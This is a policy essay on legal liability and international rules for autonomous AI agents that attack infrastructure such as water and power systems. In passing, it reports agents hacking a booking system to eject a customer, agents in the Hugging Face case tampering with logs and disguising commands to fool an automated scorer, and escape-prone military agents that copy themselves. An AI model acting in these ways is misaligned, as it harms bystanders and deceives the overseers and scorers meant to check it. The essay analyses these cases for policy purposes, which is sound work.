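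Part of Senators Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act is harsher on developers. MeriTalk reports that developers would face criminal as well as civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Leading developers test for hacking ability, so most of them would know. Their liability would then depend almost entirely on whether a jury thought their safeguards were reasonable. A developer could therefore go to prison for carelessness, which is a good reason to require compensation but a poor reason to imprison someone.

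### Who should pay for the outage?

Four parties can make an outage less likely, and each controls something different.

The user chooses the objective but may not foresee how the agent will pursue it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, which few people would have expected. It would be harsh to hold him responsible as if he had ordered a break-in, but if he had known that the agent did such things, he would have been at least careless to let it try again.

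The deployer, such as the contractor, decides which machines the agent can reach and how to stop it. The developer decides how the model behaves for every customer, and often runs the most dangerous tests itself. The infrastructure operator controls its own passwords and backups. A utility that leaves a default password on a controller has failed its customers, and a civil court could reasonably make it bear part of the loss. The utility shouldn't bear all of the loss, because then a small town would be paying for other people's experiments. Its bad password also shouldn't be a defence to a criminal charge.

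Suppose a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2 billion outage, an expected loss of $2 million. A $500,000 safeguard that halves the chance would save $1 million on average, so it is worth buying. The liability rule determines whether the developer has a financial reason to buy it.

| Rule | When the developer pays | Reason to buy the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | It knowingly disregarded a substantial risk | Weak, unless the company already recognises the risk as substantial |
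| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care | Strong, if a court would expect this safeguard and notice that it was missing |
| Strict liability | Its agent caused the harm, however careful it was | Strong: the expected saving is twice the cost |
| SB 3444 shield | It acted intentionally or recklessly, or missed the bill's conditions | Weak, unless its own published protocol requires the safeguard |

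Requiring recklessness for compensation can also reward developers for not testing their models, because a developer that never tests is less likely to know of a particular danger.

Negligence is the most likely route to liability under existing law. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), a victim would have to show that the AI company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, which becomes easier with each incident. Alston & Bird report that a company in California generally can't avoid civil liability merely because its AI acted autonomously. The victim must still show what the company should have done differently, and the company holds most of the evidence. Under negligence law, a developer also gains nothing from taking precautions beyond those a court would expect.

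Strict liability avoids that inquiry. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti hesitantly compared the developers to the owner of a tiger who left its cage unlocked. Under traditional American law, though, a tiger's keeper generally has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was securely locked, because he chose to keep a dangerous animal among people who gained nothing from it. A company that runs a hacking test for its own purposes is in a similar position towards the people in the homes on the hill.

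The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage useful work. If a developer had to pay for every escape from a test but rarely paid for harm after release, it might test less, which would make everyone less safe. Strict liability also cannot make a company pay more than it owns. The lone programmer behind a free tool such as ARTEX could pay little of a billion-dollar claim, although compulsory insurance might help cover claims against commercial developers.

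Strict civil liability seems right for harm from an agent that escapes its operator's own test, provided that developers are also liable for careless releases. Negligence suits most harm that arises from customers' use of an agent, because the developer does not choose the customers' objectives. Criminal punishment should require at least recklessness. These rules would not help a household that lost only its water service unless the statute also let it claim for that loss, because American negligence law usually offers little to people without injury or property damage.

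### The Illinois shield

Illinois bill SB 3444, by contrast, would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model and published a transparency report at release. A developer that met these conditions would therefore not be liable for critical harms caused by its negligence.

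The bill's shield covers only critical harms, so a developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of damage would have no protection, while one whose carelessness caused $1.1 billion might owe nothing. The bill's condition on human intervention would also exclude an attack that someone had steered. The developer would therefore get the most protection when an agent did the greatest harm with the least human involvement.

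Supporters can argue that very large losses are the hardest to insure and could bankrupt a useful company, and that the shield gives developers a reason to publish their safety plans. But each developer writes its own protocol, the bill requires only a "high-level summary" on each topic, and the developer has to show that it followed the protocol only up to the release. A cap on damages would address the risk of bankruptcy while still making a careless developer pay something. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and that he opposed it.

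### From a dry tap to a defendant

To apply any of these rules to an autonomous attack, somebody has to prove that the outage was an attack, that an agent chose the harmful step and that this step caused the loss. A criminal court must also know who is responsible for the agent.

Moderate doubts about each part of a causal account can add up to serious doubt about the whole. Suppose investigators are 80% sure that a water outage was an attack. If it was, they are 80% sure that an AI agent chose a particular step, and if that is also true, 80% sure that this step cut off the water. The whole account then has about a 51% chance of being right (0.8³). Civil juries usually need only find each point more likely than not, so a plaintiff could win, but a prosecutor would fall far short of proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

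A pump can stop because of a worn motor, a power cut or a technician's mistake. To show that an attack stopped it, investigators need traces of an unauthorised command, preferably from the controller and the network as well as the agent. Agents can falsify their logs as well as exaggerate in them. In the Hugging Face case, independent investigators found that agents had tried to tamper with logs and had disguised some commands as others, according to AND Magazine. The disguises appeared in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. They were aimed at an automated scorer rather than people, but such false records can also mislead investigators.

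Speed is decent evidence that software carried out the steps, but it can't show whether an agent chose them or a person scripted them in advance. The prompts and the model's outputs could settle this, if the deployer or developer kept them. Alston & Bird recommend keeping records of permissions, prompts, approvals and the tools an agent used. An offence that covers any program would make the question less important, because the prosecutor would not need to prove that AI was involved.

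Finding the person behind an agent is a separate problem. In Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer complains that nobody can verify who built the agents on American networks. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a data leak at Moltbook, an online platform for agents, where some 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each. If an owner used a false name, identifying them may be harder than identifying which agent sent a command. But if one company ran all the agents, as OpenAI did, a court does not need to identify which of about 700 got in first.

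The last link, between the step and the harm, depends partly on foresight. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* observes that agents can produce results nobody programmed or anticipated, which makes it harder to assign fault. But courts generally find it enough that the harm was of the kind that made the defendant's conduct dangerous, and he usually need not have foreseen the exact route. Letting a hacking agent stray is dangerous because it may interfere with strangers' machines. A stopped pump is that kind of harm, even if the contractor had never heard of the booster station.

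### The November outages

The email and air-traffic outages of November 2026 show how easily the first link can fail. US officials cited by Antena 3 blamed the rush to install software updates, and AND Magazine reports that the US government also denied that any foreign government was behind the outages. An attack was a natural suspicion because officials were warning about AI-assisted hacking at the time.

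The denial alone would not rule out criminals or a stray agent. The explanation about updates gives a cause that involves no attacker, and on present evidence it is the better account. Senator Jack Reed still called for an independent investigation of the halt to flights, and all 13 Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee demanded answers about its root cause. Erin Applebaum, a lawyer for passengers, warned that agencies and companies that investigate themselves are likely to take shortcuts.

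AI was still part of the cause, since there might have been no rush if models had not found the flaws. But finding a flaw so that others can fix it is lawful, and according to the officials, no agent interfered with anyone's computer.

Repairs can also destroy the evidence that would distinguish an attack from an accident. The quickest way to get water back to the homes on the hill may be to wipe the controller and reinstall its software, which could erase the command that stopped the pump. The utility should copy the controller's memory first if there is time, but if there isn't, restoring the water matters more than preserving evidence for a prosecution.

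## International rules on attacks against infrastructure

Criminal law is of little use when the evidence points to a foreign army. American prosecutors charged a Russian programmer over Triton, but they cannot try him unless they arrest him. Governments therefore also argue about such attacks under international law, which governs what states may do to each other and how a victim may respond.

None of the main rules has a human-oversight condition. They differ mostly in the harm they require, which can be compared using the two-day blackout from the earlier test of California's SB 53. In this version, a foreign army's AI agent opens the breakers. Two million people lose power and businesses lose billions, but no equipment breaks and nobody is seriously hurt.

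### One blackout under three rules

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a norm for peacetime. Under the norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine.

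The norm covers lost service as well as damage and sets no minimum for either, so it fits the blackout well. But it is voluntary, and the victim still has to identify a legal obligation that the army broke. France would probably argue that the blackout violated its sovereignty. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is, by itself, a rule that a cyber operation can break, so it would more likely argue that the blackout was an attempt to coerce its government. The norm also covers only intentional harm, and an army that had sent its agent only to spy could claim that the blackout was an accident.

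Governments generally apply the UN Charter's binding ban on the use of force to a cyber operation by comparing the operation's scale and effects with those of ordinary weapons. The Tallinn Manual, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre, lists considerations such as how severe, immediate and direct the effects are. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed centrifuges. It is much less clear whether a blackout that causes no physical damage would count. France has said that an operation without physical effects might qualify, but a government that looks for injury or destruction would probably not count such a blackout.

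If a use of force is grave enough to be an "armed attack", the victim state may respond with force in self-defence. A threshold low enough to include every outage would therefore give governments more legal grounds for war, which is a good reason not to set it that low.

The law of war, which applies only once an armed conflict exists, gives the word "attack" its own meaning. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". An army that carries out an attack must not aim at civilian objects, must avoid excessive civilian harm and must take precautions. If a cyber operation that causes a blackout is not an attack, the army can argue that most of these limits do not apply.

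The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack, even if it causes no physical damage. France also counts operations that stop a system from providing its service, even temporarily. An Israeli legal official disagreed in 2020, saying that an operation is an attack only if the army expects it to cause physical damage, injury or death. However, he accepted that cutting an airfield's electricity could be an attack if the army expected this to make an aircraft crash. The disagreement therefore narrows when an army can foresee that a blackout will kill patients in intensive care.

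| Rule | Blackout with no damage or injury | Same blackout, with burnt-out transformers and foreseeable deaths | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norm | Covered, if intentional and in breach of another obligation | Covered on the same conditions | Diplomatic pressure |
| Use of force | Disputed | Probably met | Illegal; grave cases allow self-defence |
| Attack in the law of war | Met for the Red Cross and France, not for Israel | Met | Limits that protect civilians apply |

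Water and hospitals have some protection in war that does not depend on this dispute. Armies must respect and protect medical services. Additional Protocol I also forbids states that have joined it to "render useless" drinking water installations in order to deny civilians their water, and switching off a pump can do that without breaking it. A port has no equivalent protection. (The protocol's limits on environmental damage would hardly ever apply to a blackout.)

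Whether an attack is autonomous makes little difference to which state is responsible for it. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders, and a more lenient rule for software they launch would be hard to justify. Holding a state responsible for private hackers is much harder, because the victim generally has to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled them.

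### Treaties about individual hackers

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to criminalise intentional hacking, including access without permission, damage to data and serious interference with a computer's functioning. It has no separate offence for infrastructure, so the same article covers an attack that stops a pump and one that stops a billing system.

EU Directive 2013/40 singles out infrastructure. Member states must set a maximum sentence of at least two years for most hacking offences, but at least five for intentionally interfering with a critical infrastructure system or its data. The higher maximum applies to such interference without any minimum level of harm, but it doesn't apply to someone who only gains access and looks around. This is close to the line between spying and tampering that seemed best for an infrastructure offence.

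In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a wider Convention against Cybercrime, which takes effect after 40 states ratify it. Its hacking offences resemble those in the Budapest Convention. The UN convention allows, but does not require, states to treat an effect on critical information infrastructure as an aggravating circumstance.

None of the three texts mentions autonomous attacks or human oversight of an AI agent. Where they use "automatic", it describes how computers process data. The closest rule, found in the Budapest Convention and the EU directive, is that a company can be liable if a manager's lack of supervision allowed someone under the company's authority to commit one of the offences for its benefit. That describes a badly supervised employee. If an agent breaks into a system without any person intending it, there may be no offence for which the company could be liable.

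This also affects extradition, which usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. If one country makes it a crime to launch an agent recklessly, and another has only the intentional offences that the treaties require, a contractor who recklessly caused an outage from the second country might avoid extradition to the first. A treaty would therefore help more by adding a reckless offence than by defining autonomy.

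### Red lines for AI

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Lost sales would clearly count, so the proposal would cover the blackout even though it might fall below SB 53's property-damage threshold.

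The scientists chose to prohibit an ability, and wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems would not have it. Regulators could then act before anyone was harmed. But developers may already be close to building such a system. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, although it struggled against a hardened and actively defended network. Whether such a model is "able" to cause serious losses depends on how well the victim defends itself. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave early access to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws. A strict ban on the ability would have denied those organisations the model too.

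The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers gave the example of a ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. Such a ban would still let a company study these agents in containment, but it is unclear whether an agent's escape from a test would count as a release. A September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, whose countries are the two leading AI powers, ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

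Shortly before the summit, two scholars, one from each country, published more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, her reason is that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell the resulting attack from a deliberate one.

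A rule about who initiates an attack is fairly easy for an army to follow, but an army can also satisfy it with very little control over the attack. An officer who orders an agent to disrupt a rival's grid and then does nothing more has initiated the attack, even if the agent picks every substation. The rule would ensure that a person decided to start the attack, which matters a great deal between nuclear powers, but it would do less for the people who lose power. The word "strategically" could also exclude a town's waterworks from the rule.

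Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, two governments could use the same phrase for very different levels of autonomy.

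This is a sensible aim, but negotiators on autonomous weapons have failed for years to agree on a definition. A few months earlier, Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* called for more research on real military uses of AI to define the phrase in practice, but armies keep most of those uses secret. The two countries may find it easier to agree on a short list of actions that need a named officer's approval, such as opening a breaker in the other's grid, than on a general definition.

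### Agents that an army can't recall

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that the gravest danger is a military losing control of its own weapon. An out-of-control robot tank eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a cyber agent needs neither. If the agent can copy itself to other networks, defenders also have to find every copy.

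They also think governments have strong motives to build such agents and aim them at infrastructure. A government can coerce a rival by threatening to cut off its electricity, fuel or water. A small state without nuclear weapons might want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership or cuts it off from the internet. Competition could push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly.

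Automatic retaliation has a weakness as a deterrent that Dubber and Lazar do not discuss. A threat deters only rivals who know about it, but a state that reveals it has an agent inside a rival's grid gives the rival a reason to search for the agent. The state could announce the agent's existence without naming the targets, though a rival might not believe it. Deterrence is therefore a real motive for automatic retaliation, but probably a weaker one than it is for nuclear weapons, which still work after everybody knows about them.

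The evidence for uncontrolled spread is mixed. Dubber and Lazar point to WannaCry and NotPetya, which were only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt, yet did more than $14 billion of damage. But a capable AI model is far larger and needs powerful hardware. They reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent could put its full model only on suitable machines and leave small programs elsewhere. They concede that running a model across scattered, unreliable machines would be slow and difficult, and say they know of no public evidence that any state has deployed a fully autonomous agent.

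Their case is good enough to justify precautions, especially those that would help against any attacker, such as separating networks, keeping manual controls and storing important records offline. Their forecast that a rogue agent would be nearly impossible to eradicate is less convincing. The human-oversight condition fits this scenario unusually well because the danger comes from the army's inability to stop the agent.

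### The civilian who configures an agent and leaves

Large numbers of civilians now take part in wartime hacking. Ukraine's volunteer IT Army had about 300,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. Hacking could make these civilians lawful targets, because civilians lose their protection from deliberate attack while they take a direct part in hostilities.

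Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it involves enough harm, is connected to the conflict, and causes the harm directly. The act must cause the harm in one step, or be an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that does. Planting a mine meets this causation test, however long the mine takes to explode, but financing or manufacturing weapons doesn't, even if the attack would have been impossible without it.

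*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) applies this test to three volunteers. The first uses a chatbot to help write an attack program and runs it himself. The second approves each step that an AI agent proposes. Both directly cause the harm. The third tells a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military supplier, launches them and leaves. The agents choose the machines, methods and timing over hours or days.

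According to Saito and colleagues, those choices put too many steps between the third volunteer and the harm. He also isn't part of a coordinated operation, because no other people are carrying one out and most of its content did not exist when he acted. The test would therefore class him with weapons researchers, which they think conflicts with the rule's purpose.

One objection is that a computer worm also spreads by itself, yet the person who released it clearly caused the damage. Saito and colleagues answer that a worm follows decisions its programmer made in advance, while the agents make new ones from information they gather later. It isn't clear that this difference should matter. A weapons manufacturer is remote from the harm because somebody else must still decide to use the weapon. After the volunteer launches his agents, no other person has to decide anything, so he is much more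 like the person who plants the mine.

How much he specified seems more important. Saito and colleagues propose a five-level scale, from a complete plan of attack at level one to a bare objective at level five. They think existing law is adequate at levels three and four, where a person names the target or at least its scope. They put the third volunteer at level five, but he named the organisation to attack, so he arguably belongs at level four. Someone who told his agents to disrupt the enemy's fuel supply and let them pick the installations would be a harder case. Saito and colleagues suggest that companies hosting agents could record these levels, but acknowledge that hackers who run agents on their own computers would leave no such record.

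Even if the volunteer takes a direct part in hostilities, it is hard to say for how long. The enemy could almost never lawfully target him if his participation ended when he stopped typing, but might claim a right to bomb his house while he sleeps if it lasted as long as the agents run. A narrow reading of how long he participates is safer, because a mistake would kill somebody, possibly along with his family. That reading would not excuse him, since a state can still prosecute a civilian hacker whom its army may not shoot, and a criminal court would apply its own rules on causation.

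### Why governments resist a ban

Dubber and Lazar take the danger of military AI agents very seriously but doubt that an international ban would work. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government that showed them its hacking tools would reveal the software flaws those tools exploit, and its rivals would fix the flaws. Code is also easy to copy. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, criminals and other states could use them.

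A ban limited to unsupervised attacks would be even harder to verify, because a government accused of breaking it could produce an officer who claimed to have watched the whole operation. The human-oversight condition raises the same problem of proof in a criminal court.

Deniability makes this worse, because a government can give an AI agent to a criminal group and deny responsibility for the resulting attack. The victim could then know that somebody broke the rule but not whom to accuse.

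Many governments would also rather keep the option of attacking infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, while Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve US dominance. Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson and Jiang's proposals.

Dubber and Lazar's weakest objection is that a ban might make defenders complacent. Criminals would keep attacking utilities whatever governments signed, so a waterworks would have much the same reasons to protect its pumps.

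### A hotline and narrower prohibitions

A hotline avoids most of these objections because it doesn't require anyone to give up a weapon. Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country would mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. An official could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

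The leaders of the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The American account of the September summit added a channel for reporting incidents, while the Chinese account affirmed that AI must remain under human control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that these arrangements cannot be enforced or verified. She regards them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and may prevent accidental escalation, rather than as arms control.

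A hotline works only if somebody answers it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She thinks officials in Beijing will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A government also can't report an incident it has not noticed, and it might be as slow to recognise its own AI agents as OpenAI was after the Hugging Face break-in.

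The caller may also be lying. An army that blacked out a city on purpose could claim that its agent had malfunctioned. The claim would be more believable if the caller immediately helped end the attack, for example by shutting down the agent and identifying the accounts it had taken over. The two governments could agree in advance on what that help should include.

Narrow prohibitions could accompany the hotline. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which shows that the two countries can accept a limit when neither sees much advantage in crossing it. A ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems would be a natural next step. Hospitals and drinking water systems would be good targets to protect next, since their military value is usually small and the law of war already protects them.

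The prohibition should cover every cyberattack on hospitals and water systems, whether or not a human supervised it. An officer's approval would then be no excuse. The rule would also be easier to enforce, because victims could show from their own pumps and records that someone had broken it, although they would still have to find out who was responsible.
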